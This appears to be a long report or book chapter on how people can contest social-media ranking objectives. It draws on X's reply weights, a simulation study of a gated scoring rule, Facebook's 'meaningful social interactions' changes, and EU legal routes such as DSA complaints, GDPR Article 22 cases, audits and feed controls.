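Labelling errors increase the required sample further. Suppose the researchers use a language model that recognises 80% of hostile posts but also wrongly labels 10% of harmless ones as hostile. It would label 24.0% of posts as hostile in the first group and 25.4% in the second, which shrinks the difference from 2 points to 1.4. The required sample then rises from 6,500 to about 14,900 posts per group, before any correction for resemblance between posts. It is worth having people check a few hundred of the model's labels before deciding how many users to recruit.

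## Tracing an effect to a choice in the objective

A researcher who finds more hostile posts in X's ranked feed than in the date-ordered one has measured an effect of the whole ranking. The reply weight may be responsible, but so may the prediction model, the choice of candidate posts or the people who write hostile posts. Even companies with complete records struggle to separate these causes. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Chen, 2026) describes the problem at Netflix, where counts of views and clicks reflect a title's quality but also the model's behaviour, the title's presentation on screen and the size of its audience. The Netflix framework therefore estimates what the recommender would have done, and how people would have responded, without a particular title or model decision.

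### From an effect to a setting, and from a setting to a purpose

A challenger may want to show both that a setting produced an effect and that the platform chose the setting for a particular purpose, which require different evidence. Franck and Peitz use the term *inferential gap* for the distance between a design lever (something the platform can adjust) and the objective behind it. They discuss counterfactuals, incentives and effects as three kinds of evidence that bear on this gap.

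For the shop that ranks a €60 lamp above a €20 one, a counterfactual would be the same list with only the commission changed. If the €60 lamp drops when its commission rate matches the other's, commission affects the order. The shop's accounts would show its incentives. At commission rates of 15% and 5%, it earns €9 on the €60 lamp and €1 on the €20 one. The effects are the consequences for customers and makers, such as higher spending or more returned lamps.

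Incentives and effects prove little on their own. Honest shops also earn more on some products than on others, and customers may spend more because the expensive lamp is better. The counterfactual is much harder to explain away, but a challenger would still need a memo, a launch metric or a witness to show why somebody put commission into the formula.

The estimated effect also depends on the counterfactual. Franck and Peitz distinguish between counterfactuals that hold the market fixed and those that let sellers change their prices, enter or leave in response to a new ranking rule. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a practice helps or harms people. Suppose the shop starts ranking by the customer's gain, and the maker of the €60 lamp cuts its price to €45 to regain first place. An analyst who kept the old prices would miss the price cut, which may be the main benefit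 of the new rule.

### A rebuilt version of X's ranker

Li and Gao isolated one component of X's recommender, the step that combines predicted reactions into a score. They wanted to know whether this step helps posts that link to unreliable websites. Since they could not experiment on X itself, they built a simulation:

1. They took 40.3 million posts about the US election from May to November 2024. They labelled a post by the website it linked to, using a list of unreliable sites and a list of mainstream news outlets. About 2.2% of the posts received a label.
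2. They trained a neural network of the type X published in 2023 to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes from 18 facts about the author, the post and the time.
3. They combined the predictions using X's 2023 weights and chose a weight of 2.0 for quotes, which the published list lacked. A post with twice the median score received twice the median exposure.
4. They calibrated the model to match three features of real replies: the share of posts with none, the average number among the rest, and how much that number varied.
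5. They drew 2,500 posts from each credibility class and ran each scoring rule 100 times, keeping everything else fixed.

In the calibrated model, low-credibility posts received 22.1% of the exposure that went to labelled posts, compared with 20.6% of the views on X. This comparison is a useful check because Li and Gao had fitted the model to replies, not views. The model was less accurate about concentration, giving the top tenth of posts 82.5% of exposure when they actually received 98.1%.

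Their argument concerns the *marginal rate of substitution*, which is how much predicted replying an extra unit of predicted liking can replace:

rate = (∂S/∂p_like) ÷ (∂S/∂p_reply)

Each term on the right measures how much the score S rises when one prediction rises slightly. In a weighted sum with the 2023 weights, the rate is 0.5 ÷ 13.5, or 1/27, for every post, even one that nobody is likely to reply to. Li and Gao prove that any rule with constant rates of this kind orders posts the same way as some weighted sum. A platform that changes only the weights can therefore change the rate but can't make it vary from post to post.

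Their preferred alternative does make it depend on the post. They class replies and quotes as thoughtful reactions, and likes and reposts as quick ones, and add a gate:

gated score = S × σ((R − θ) ÷ s)

R is the number of points a post earns from predicted replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how gradually the gate opens. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a post exactly at the threshold keeps half its score. In the main test, θ is 1 and s is 0.5, so a post with half a point from thoughtful reactions and half a point from quick ones keeps 27% of its score. For that post, a small rise in the predicted chance of a reply increases the score as much as a rise about 66 times as large in the chance of a like. With three points from thoughtful reactions instead, that ratio falls to about 30, close to the original ratio of 27.

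The simulation produced these changes in the average exposure of low-credibility posts relative to credible ones. A post with the median score received about 101 exposures.

| Change to the 2023 formula | Change in relative exposure |
|---|---|
| Halve the reply weight | +1.5 |
| Use X's 2026 weights | +0.8, not statistically significant |
| Penalise a high ratio of quick to thoughtful reactions | −2.6 |
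| Let quick reactions only multiply the thoughtful points | −16.1 |
| Add the threshold gate | −37.8 |

Li and Gao also tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them helped low-credibility posts. Counting only replies and quotes achieved 6.9% of the gate's effect. The best set achieved 74.6%, but it counted only quotes, which would produce a very different feed. The best set that kept the order of posts close to X's own achieved 24.3%.

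The 2026 result is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to +2.2. But the model predicts only four reactions, while X's 2026 list also includes weights for copied links, pauses, blocks and reports. The test therefore covers the cut in the reply weight but not the whole list.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

Li and Gao's description of the gate as narrowing a credibility gap is easy to misread. In their labelled data, the average credible post already had about three times as many views as the average low-credibility one, and the gate extends that lead.

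The −37.8 figure also probably overstates how powerful the gate would be. The simulator compares each score with the median. The gate reduces many scores, which lowers the median and so increases the exposure of posts that pass. With total exposure held constant, the low-credibility share falls by 5.0%, for example from 40% of exposure to 38%. Li and Gao don't report this figure for the weight changes, so it's unclear how much better the gate is on this measure.

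A placebo test raises another doubt. The researchers built a similar gate that required likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. Its effect was 12.1 smaller but still about two-thirds of the original, so much of the original effect may come from penalising posts that attract little engagement of any kind. However, the two gates demoted opposite types of post, and only the original demoted those that relied on quick reactions, which supports the original gate.

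Users might not notice the gate. It left the same posts in the top 10%, which Li and Gao present as good news for platforms worried about engagement. But X shows only about 35 of a few thousand candidate posts. If the top tenth of each user's candidates also stayed the same, the gate would remove hardly anything that users see.

The direction of the result held in all 46 robustness checks, which varied the prediction model, its training data, the period and the division between quick and thoughtful reactions. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one technical choice, but not every check adds to it. Those that varied the number of simulated users returned identical figures, because that number has no influence on the simulated exposure. None of the 46 tested what happens when authors adapt or when the platform retrains its model on the new behaviour.

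A model that never retrains, like the one Li and Gao used, captures only the immediate effect of a new formula, and retraining can matter a great deal. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Moro (2026) simulates restaurant recommendations in four US metropolitan areas. At least a fifth of venues stopped receiving visits, and more than half of this loss came from retraining. The figure doesn't carry over to X, because restaurants have limited seats and posts do not.

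Labelling posts by source also doesn't establish whether they are accurate, since an unreliable site can publish a true story and a mainstream outlet a false one. Li and Gao asked a language model to rate the claims in 400 posts and found that the gate demoted misleading posts slightly less than others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts to which X users had attached fact-checking notes. The study therefore supports a complaint that X's formula helps unreliable sources that rely on quick reactions, but not a complaint that it favours false claims.

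### Five posts ranked three ways

A researcher who has the predictions can reorder the same posts under a changed objective, which is called *counterfactual reranking*. The invented log below covers one user in the shopkeeper's town whose screen fits three posts. The fifth column uses the 2023 weights, and the sixth cuts the reply weight to 5.0. The last column restores the 2023 weights but multiplies the score of any post with less than a 2% chance of a reply by a quarter, which is a simpler version of the gate.

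| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | 2023 weights | Reply weight 5.0 | Reply threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story mocking the shopkeeper | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.855 (1st) | 0.345 (3rd) | 0.855 (1st) |
| Rumour with no source | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 0.518 (2nd) | 0.475 (1st) | 0.129 (4th) |
| Report on a council meeting | 3% | 2% | 10% | 0.475 (3rd) | 0.220 (4th) | 0.475 (2nd) |
| Photo of a cat | 1% | 2% | 60% | 0.455 (4th) | 0.370 (2nd) | 0.114 (5th) |
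| Gardening question | 2.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.358 (5th) | 0.145 (5th) | 0.358 (3rd) |

Cutting the reply weight moves the mocking story down two places, but it puts the rumour first and pushes the council report off the screen. The threshold removes the rumour and makes room for the gardening question. It doesn't help the shopkeeper, because the formula counts angry and thoughtful replies the same. The threshold also moves the harmless cat photo to the bottom. With a threshold of 1%, the photo would come third and the gardening question would be off the screen, so the platform still makes a value trade-off when it sets the threshold.

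The log also shows how much the reply weight contributed to the shopkeeper's trouble. The rumour ranks above the mocking story once the weight falls below about 7.4, but the story stays on the screen until the weight falls below 0.83. X's actual cut to 5.0 would have moved the story down without hiding it from this user. A thousand such logs could show how many people would no longer have seen the story after that cut.

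Reranking keeps the posts and predictions fixed, so it shows how a change would affect the first feed, but not the feed a year later. It also can't bring back posts that an earlier filter removed before anyone recorded them.

### What the platform would have to hand over

Li and Gao had to estimate the predictions themselves, and their data did not record which users saw which posts. To rerank a real feed, researchers would need one row for each candidate post in a sample of feed requests, with these fields:

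| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Coded identifiers for the request, user, author and post | Rebuilding each list and grouping results by user or author |
| Time, model version and experiment group | Establishing which version of the recommender produced the list |
| Source of the candidate, and whether the user follows the author | Separating the choice of candidates from their ranking |
| Every predicted probability | Recalculating the score under other rules |
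| All weights and bonuses in force | Reproducing the original score |
| Score after each later adjustment, and the reason for any removal | Finding effects that come from outside the weights |
| Final position, and whether the post appeared on screen | Measuring exposure |
| The user's later reactions, complaints and survey answers | Checking the forecasts and the proxies |
| Text, links and labels as stored at the time | Classifying posts, including ones since deleted |

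Researchers should begin by reproducing the original order. If they can't, a rule or a field is missing, and any new ranking they calculate will be unreliable. A sample of 1,000 requests with 1,500 candidates each has 1.5 million rows, which is manageable. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the rows contain predictions about what each person will do. Giving vetted researchers access through a secure system is therefore better than publishing the data.

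To predict how users would react to a new order of posts, researchers would also need results from experiments in which the platform varied the order at random. Otherwise they would know little about how users respond to posts that the old formula nearly always ranked low.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had both the logs and the experiments, and leaked documents show what its staff learned from them. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like earned one point in the internal scoring system, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve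 users' well-being. According to internal memos, the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other engagement.

Staff had little time to choose the weights. CNN Business quotes a question from an internal note of December 2017 about how to set them scientifically in little more than a month. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch.

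The head of the publisher BuzzFeed soon complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best, though he also had a commercial interest in how the feed treated his company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is direct testimony about a cause, but the team was explaining its own conduct. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in 2017, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of Facebook's weights.

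The party's account also shows the difference between the two kinds of counterfactual. Suppose a party publishes 100 posts, half of them negative, and all get equal exposure. A new formula then doubles the exposure of negative posts, so they make up 67% of what people see from the party. If the party responds by making 80 of its posts negative, that share rises to 89%. An analyst who reranked those later posts under the old formula would get 80%, and would attribute only 9 points of the 39-point rise from the original 50% to the new formula.

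Facebook's data scientists had better evidence than the complaints. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder. They then identified a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. When they reduced this component for posts about civic matters and health, less false content spread. Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020.

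Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan, proposed testing three possible remedies in most of the countries, other than the United States, that the company considered at high risk of violence. It would assign 3% of users to the three test conditions and 1% to a control group for a month. One condition would slow posts that spread quickly through reshares, another would demote posts at least two reshares from the original, and the third would remove the downstream prediction for all topics. Staff would compare the effects on inflammatory content, misinformation and the company's growth metrics. Because users in every group would live through the same news events, a difference between groups would suggest that the ranking change had caused it.

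The documents also contain evidence about incentives. According to an April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version of the downstream change but would not launch it if it significantly reduced MSI. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That may be true, but the data scientists had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded outrage and falsehood. The tests on civic and health posts are strong evidence that it rewarded falsehood. The evidence that the 2018 weights made politics angrier is weaker, since it rests on complaints, surveys and the judgement of staff.

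Even Facebook's employees could find it hard to explain a single post's position. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists the leaked ranking documents, including memos on changes to the MSI metric in 2020 and a test that reduced the influence of angry reactions. In another document, an employee laments the loss of an internal tool for understanding why a post ranked where it did. An affected party would need much the same tool to explain a post's position.

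### How much proof each forum should require

A request for a test needs the least evidence. The platform can try a lower reply weight on 1% of users for a month and then restore the old one, so a plausible mechanism and a reranking of some real feeds should be enough to justify the experiment. If the platform refuses, it should explain what result it expects and why.

A regulator also needs only a specific, documented suspicion to demand data, because the data may be the only way to settle the matter. It should have much firmer evidence before imposing a fine or a permanent change. Franck and Peitz treat intervention while the objective is still in doubt as a separate question. One reasonable approach is to limit the order to what the evidence supports. For example, a regulator that knows a ranked feed increases hostility, but not which setting is responsible, could require an experiment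 that varies the suspected settings one at a time before it orders a particular weight.

The rule also determines what the regulator has to prove. Under the Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing, showing that the shop's own lamp loses its place when only the brand changes would be strong evidence of a breach, whatever the shop's motive. ICLE, a US think tank critical of the Act, objects that it does not tie intervention to measurable harm to consumers and gives companies few ways to dispute its assumptions. The objection is stronger where a regulator applies an open-ended standard such as fairness than where it can test two nearly identical products. Under the DSA, the regulator is concerned with systemic risk, so an experiment on the whole feed can be important evidence even if nobody has yet traced the result to one weight.

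A claim for compensation usually requires the closest link between the choice and the harm. English and US civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and some European courts expect greater certainty. The shopkeeper would have to show that customers stayed away because of the ranking and not just because somebody wrote the story. A log like the one above would help the platform if its lawyers could use it to show that the story would have stayed on the screen under any reasonable reply weight. Logs from many users would help the shopkeeper more if they showed that most people who saw the story would not have seen it under a formula the platform had already tested and rejected.

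## Individual complaints, appeals and feed controls

Most people who dislike how a ranking affects them will never obtain its logs or run an experiment, but they can file a complaint, appeal a decision or change their settings. Two hypothetical people in the EU illustrate how much these options can achieve. The first is a history teacher who posts videos that end with a question and draw many replies. In one week in March, the average audience per video falls from 40,000 to 6,000. The second is a reader on the same platform who is tired of the angry arguments in the feed.

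The teacher's rights depend on why the account's reach fell, so the teacher first has to find out the cause. The platform may have penalised the account or given replies less weight, or viewers may have lost interest. Leerssen (2023) explains in *An end to shadow banning* that even a steep drop doesn't reveal the cause, because reach fluctuates constantly and most platforms show authors little more than total views and reactions.

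### The right to a statement of reasons

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that restricts a post or account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms must send the user a statement of reasons. This applies to demotion as well as removal. The statement must cover what the platform did and for how long, the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the law or term involved, and how to challenge the decision. The duty applies from the date of the restriction, "regardless of why or how it was imposed" (as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The main exception is deceptive bulk advertising, because spammers who learned of a penalty could open new accounts.

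News organisations get more protection. The European Commission told the European Parliament that, since August 2025, very large platforms have had to give these organisations reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platforms' terms.

A teacher who receives no statement still can't tell whether the platform imposed no penalty or illegally hid one. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on X, was in this position in October 2023. He had posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's detection system flagged the post, and X hid his account from search and kept his posts out of the feeds of people who didn't follow him. X lifted the restriction five days later, after finding that the post broke no rule. He learned of the restriction only because other users told him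 they couldn't find him.

Mekić sued without a lawyer under the European small claims procedure and asked for $1.87 of his subscription fee. X argued that it had restricted an account, not "specific information", which is Article 17's term. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected this argument on 5 July because hiding a whole account also hides each post. It also held that the number of messages X handles did not excuse it. The court found unfair a term that allowed X to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason.

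Mekić had also brought a case under the GDPR. As Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) sets out, Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. X argued that its decision was not automated because people had chosen the detector's parameters. On 4 July, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that no human had been involved in the decision to restrict the account. It found the effect significant because Mekić used the account professionally and being linked to child abuse could have had serious consequences for him. The court ordered X to explain the decision well enough for him to contest it, and to disclose his reputation scores and the notes about him in Guano, its internal log of actions taken on accounts.

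X then handed over the notes with large parts blacked out. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of the redactions. X could withhold the names of staff and the exact times of automated actions, since those times might help people who run bots. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that X faces a fine of €4,000 for every day it fails to comply. The dispute over explaining the five-day restriction had lasted two and a half years.

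The case helps the teacher if the platform has imposed a hidden penalty, although proving one may be harder than it was for Mekić. Anyone can type a name into a search box, but Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that a demotion inside a recommender is much less visible. The Amsterdam court also noted that an access request does not give anyone a right to the algorithm itself.

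### Complaints to the platform and to an outside body

Under Article 20, the teacher has six months after learning of a restriction to complain to the platform. Complaining is free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions in this way, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and gives a reversal rate of 39.1%, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints.

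These figures show that complaining is worthwhile, but they aren't error rates for all moderation decisions, since people mostly complain about decisions that look wrong to them. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure, which makes it hard to keep the evidence needed to take a complaint further.

Article 21 provides that step by letting users take a dispute to a certified independent body, usually free of charge. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the fullest recent figures. The centre, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not X, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Users won 88% of its roughly 10,300 decisions. Most of these wins were by default, because platforms failed to supply the content in 72% of all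 the cases decided. When the centre's staff did review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

Users who win a dispute may still see no change, because the decisions don't bind the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports outcomes at User Rights, a dispute settlement body where some of them work. Nearly 90% of disputes with TikTok ended in line with the body's recommendation, compared with about 13% of disputes with Meta. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta's platforms got what they wanted.

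Appeals Centre Europe started accepting disputes about demotion only in March 2026. Its reviewers check whether the platform followed its own policies, and they take human rights into account. The teacher could therefore argue that a video about a battle didn't break the rule on violent content. But if the platform has reduced the weight it gives to replies, it hasn't applied a content policy to the teacher's videos, so the reviewers have no policy decision to check.

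### Where a penalty ends and ordinary ranking begins

A Belgian politician successfully challenged a loss of reach that Meta had attributed to ordinary ranking. Stolle (2024) recounts in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* that the company reduced the reach of his Facebook page in 2021 after posts that it said broke its rules. The Ghent Court of Appeal held in June 2024 that this breached Article 22 of the GDPR, because software had imposed the penalty and he had no way to contest it. According to Leerssen, he won €27,279.03, partly for advertisements he had bought to reach his own followers.

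After 2021 his reach recovered somewhat but stayed well below its 2020 level, and he argued that the penalty was still in force. Meta replied that it had lifted the penalty, that reach depends on many ranking factors, and that a platform-wide change in 2021 had reduced the distribution of social content. The court found this persuasive and awarded nothing for the later period.

The politician couldn't prove his claim that an old penalty continued. The court did not hold that ordinary ranking is always lawful, but Meta succeeded by pointing to a platform-wide change, without having to justify it to the people whose reach it reduced.

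The DSA draws a similar line in Article 17, which covers only restrictions based on illegality or a breach of the platform's terms. Leerssen suggests defining demotion as a later adjustment to an engagement-based relevance score. He accepts that this definition leaves out the power a platform exercises through the general design of its ranking. The table applies both tests to possible causes of the teacher's loss. A court has ruled on a case like the one in the second row, and the other answers are interpretations of the text.

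| What reduced the teacher's reach | Can the teacher appeal under the DSA? |
|---|---|
| A classifier marks a video as breaking the rule on violence, and the platform halves its score | Yes |
| The platform hides the whole account from strangers because it suspects a breach | Yes, as in Mekić's case |
| A classifier decides that a video fishes for replies, so predicted replies stop counting | Uncertain. The case is stronger if the platform's terms forbid such posts |
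| A third post by the same author keeps only 43.75% of its score | Probably not. The platform adjusts the score but accuses nobody of breaking a rule |
| The platform cuts the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 | No |
| A retrained model predicts fewer replies to history videos | No |

A platform can move a penalty from a separate rule into its prediction model without changing the penalty's effect. Suppose a video scores 0.40 and a rule halves the score of anything labelled "low quality", leaving 0.20. Engineers could instead feed the label into the model, which might learn to predict half as many reactions and produce the same 0.20. The teacher would lose as many viewers, but there would be no separate adjustment to report. Asking why the platform attached the label would make more sense than asking where the label enters the software. If the label records a suspected breach of the terms, the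 platform should give the author reasons whether it applies the penalty through a rule or through the model.

Article 22 of the GDPR might cover more cases than the DSA, since it doesn't depend on a breach of any rule. A teacher who earns a living from videos could argue that the ranking of those videos has a significant effect on them. But it would be difficult to identify the decision, because a platform ranks a video separately for each viewer, and the teacher's loss results from many thousands of small decisions about what to show other people. The weight used in all of them is a general rule, not a decision about the teacher. The Amsterdam and Ghent courts didn't have to resolve this, because in both cases the platform had singled out one account.

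Where Article 22 does apply, the EU's Court of Justice has set out what people can learn. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone would not be enough, but the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. For a penalised creator, a good explanation of this kind would show how the same feeds would be ranked without the penalty.

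### Sellers have had wider rights

Since 2020, the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation has covered how marketplaces and app stores rank the businesses that sell to consumers through them. Article 5 requires the service to disclose the main parameters that determine ranking, the reasons for their relative importance, and any effect of payment, but not to publish its algorithm. The maker of the €20 lamp could use this rule to ask whether commission affects its ranking. The teacher would be covered only when selling something, such as a course.

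The complaint procedure in Article 11 is wider than the DSA's. It covers a service's measures or behaviour that affect a business using it, so a seller can complain about a ranking change without first showing that it was a penalty. The service must consider the complaint and explain the outcome, but it doesn't have to change the ranking or show that its choice was fair.

These rights may not last. In November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, which DWF's *Tech / Data* (2025) describes as a package to simplify European digital regulation. It would repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation and reword Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The European Parliament and the Council must adopt each change before it takes effect, so anyone preparing a complaint should check which text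 is in force.

### What the reader can do with feed controls

A reader who is tired of angry arguments has no decision to appeal, because nobody has restricted that reader. They can only use buttons such as "not interested" or switch to the feed without profiling that very large platforms must offer. Users have struggled to find that feed and keep it selected. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta changed its design for Dutch users in January 2026 after losing to Bits of Freedom in court.

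Estimates of how well YouTube's feedback buttons work differ widely. Mozilla analysed recommendations donated by 22,722 users for *Does This Button Work?* (2022), comparing people whose rejections reached YouTube with a control group whose rejections did not. Pressing "not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick used test accounts to watch many videos on one topic, then tried to remove that topic from the accounts' recommendations. Pressing "not interested" removed 88% of videos on that topic from the home page on average.

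The accounts had a single interest and rejected it persistently, while Mozilla's volunteers had long histories and mixed tastes. The button can therefore work, but most people will probably get the weaker result. It is particularly poorly suited to the reader's complaint because anger isn't a topic. A reader who rejects ten angry arguments about politics may see less politics without seeing any less anger.

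Many people don't know that the buttons exist. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American YouTube users, and 44% had never noticed the "not interested" button. Most of those who knew of it had used it.

Platforms have little obligation to offer better controls. Reviglio and Fabbri find that platforms read Article 27 of the DSA as requiring them to make existing controls accessible, not to create any. By contrast, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, shows users the interests it has inferred about them and lets them remove an interest or set how much it counts. Chinese law requires platforms to let users select or remove such tags.

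Far more people say they would prefer a personalised feed than a random one. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Asked which feed they would prefer, 37.8% chose one based on what they had watched or read before, 18.1% one based on similar users, and 19.4% one in random order. The other 24.7% didn't know. Germans were the most inclined to reject personalisation and Brazilians the least.

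The survey measured intentions in late 2022, before the DSA required platforms to offer the choice. It also tested a random feed, which few people would want, so it may understate interest in a feed ordered by date. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 24% of the X users normally used date order, which suggests that a minority do want it where the option is easy to find.

People who knew more about how recommenders work and people who worried about privacy were both more likely to choose the random feed. Those who thought social media harms health, democracy or social life were no more likely to choose it, once the researchers had controlled for other factors. They may see these as problems they can't solve by changing their own settings.

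Feed controls take effect quickly, are free to use and don't require users to prove that anything is wrong. They also accommodate different preferences, since one user can avoid arguments that another enjoys. A regulator could not do this by imposing the same reply weight on everyone.

However, a control leaves the default objective in place for everyone else, so it does nothing for the shopkeeper. The people who switch may also be those who would have complained most, so the platform receives fewer objections to its default. Controls work well for users who want to avoid seeing certain content, but poorly for people who want to stop it from spreading.

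### What an appeal against a trade-off would need

An appeal against a trade-off would test whether the platform can justify a general choice and would have to start from many complaints, unlike an appeal over one post or account.

The teacher's loss of reach proves little on its own, because some authors lose reach every week. Two hundred complaints from authors whose videos draw many replies, all dated after 2 March, suggest a common cause. Campaign groups already pool disputes in this way. digiQ in Slovakia, the "Never Again" Association in Poland and MDI Global in Belgium sent Appeals Centre Europe large numbers of cases about hate speech that platforms had left online. The centre sided with them in 68% of the more than 1,000 cases it reviewed and passed examples to the EU bodies that report on systemic risks. But it knows of only a handful of decisions that the platforms carried out,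 and it judges each dispute separately, without commenting on policy in general.

An appeal body would have to look for the pattern and then test it. It couldn't measure the pattern from complaints, because authors whose audience has grown don't complain. Suppose a platform has 100,000 authors and chance alone halves the reach of 2% of them each month. Two thousand authors could then complain in good faith even if the recommender hadn't changed. The body would therefore need reach figures for a random sample of authors, from before and after the suspected change.

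The appeal body would also need the power to make the platform explain what it wanted to achieve, which alternatives it tested and who lost out. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has shown that a judge can examine confidential records line by line without publishing them, and an appeal body could do the same with test results. Suppose the platform answers that it cut the reply weight because readers regretted many of the arguments that the old weight promoted. The change that took away the teacher's audience would then be the one the reader wanted, and the body should hear from both people before judging the platform's reason. The teacher might lose, but would at least learn why and could dispute the evidence.

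The platform must also have a duty to answer. When it fails to send a deleted post to Appeals Centre Europe, the centre can find for the user by default, and the remedy is to restore the post. But a default ruling against a reply weight of 5.0 would leave open what number should replace it. If the platform doesn't respond, the body hearing the complaint could instead publish a finding that the platform has not justified its choice and refer the case to the regulator.

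Platforms could object that every change leaves some people worse off and that they would spend their time answering complaints. Requiring only one reasoned reply to each pattern of complaints, and only when it reaches a minimum number or a recognised organisation backs it, would limit the work. Marketers would organise complaints too, so platforms should consider a complaint that many people make, but the number of complaints should not decide the outcome.

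People without an account would also need standing to appeal. The DSA is a partial precedent, since it lets anyone report a post as illegal and complain if the platform leaves it up. The shopkeeper can therefore challenge the mocking story, but not the formula that spread it. Anyone who can show that the platform widely distributed posts about them should be able to appeal against the formula. The shopkeeper may not be able to show this alone, but a traders' association with similar cases from fifty towns would have a better chance.

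## Risk assessments, statutory audits and complaints to regulators

The European Commission can question a platform's general design choices, such as the weight it gives replies, if they create a systemic risk. No appeal body in the EU can make a platform justify such choices. Under the DSA, every very large online platform must assess the risks of its own service each year, reduce them, pay an auditor to check its work and publish the results. Outsiders can contribute evidence during this process. In November 2026 the Commission used these duties for the first time to challenge what a major feed optimises.

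### The yearly cycle

Article 34 requires a platform to assess systemic risks once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; and public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being. The platform has to consider how its recommender's design influences each of them.

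Article 35 then requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. Slaughter and May explain in a client briefing that these may include adapting the recommender, so the duty can extend to the ranking objective. But the platform first chooses which measures to take, and it may prefer adding a reminder to take a break to changing the ranking formula.

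Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays an independent firm to audit its compliance every year. If the result is not fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and within a month the platform must either set out how it will follow them or justify its refusal. This comes close to contestation, because someone outside the company can oblige it to give reasons, but only the auditor can do so.

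Article 42 requires the platform to publish the risk report, the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material first. According to CERRE's *Cross-cutting Issues for DSA Systemic Risk Management* (2024), only the Commission and the coordinator in the provider's home country see the full risk assessment.

The information in the public versions is also old by the time they appear. Google's second audit covered the year from 1 June 2024, and the auditor finished on 27 August 2025. Platforms published that round of reports in late November and early December, so a ranking change from the start of the period was almost 18 months old by then.

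Slaughter and May describe the scheme as one of self-incrimination, since a platform has to explain why its own service is dangerous. A platform that describes a risk frankly gives the Commission material for a case. Leaving the risk out also breaks the law, but the omission may go unnoticed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compares the EU reports of Meta and TikTok with internal documents from US lawsuits. Both companies had studied how their recommenders and other features prolong use, yet their EU reports dealt mainly with harmful content. Meta had also correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. If a risk report mentioned such a reminder, readers would need that forecast to judge how useful the reminder was.

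### Where an outsider can get in

| Point of entry | What an outsider can do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Send the platform measurements, or ask it to consult the people affected | The DSA's preamble encourages consultation, but Article 34 does not require it |
| Audit | Send the auditor studies that contradict the platform's account | The auditor may use them. The platform must respond only to what the auditor recommends |
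| Published reports | Compare the platform's statements with independent data | Nobody has to reply |
| Complaint under Article 53 | Complain to the coordinator in one's own country, alone or through an organisation | The coordinator must assess the complaint and may pass it on. Both sides have a right to be heard and to learn its status |
| Evidence for the Commission | Send measurements or documents directly. Employees can use an anonymous channel | The Commission decides whether to act |

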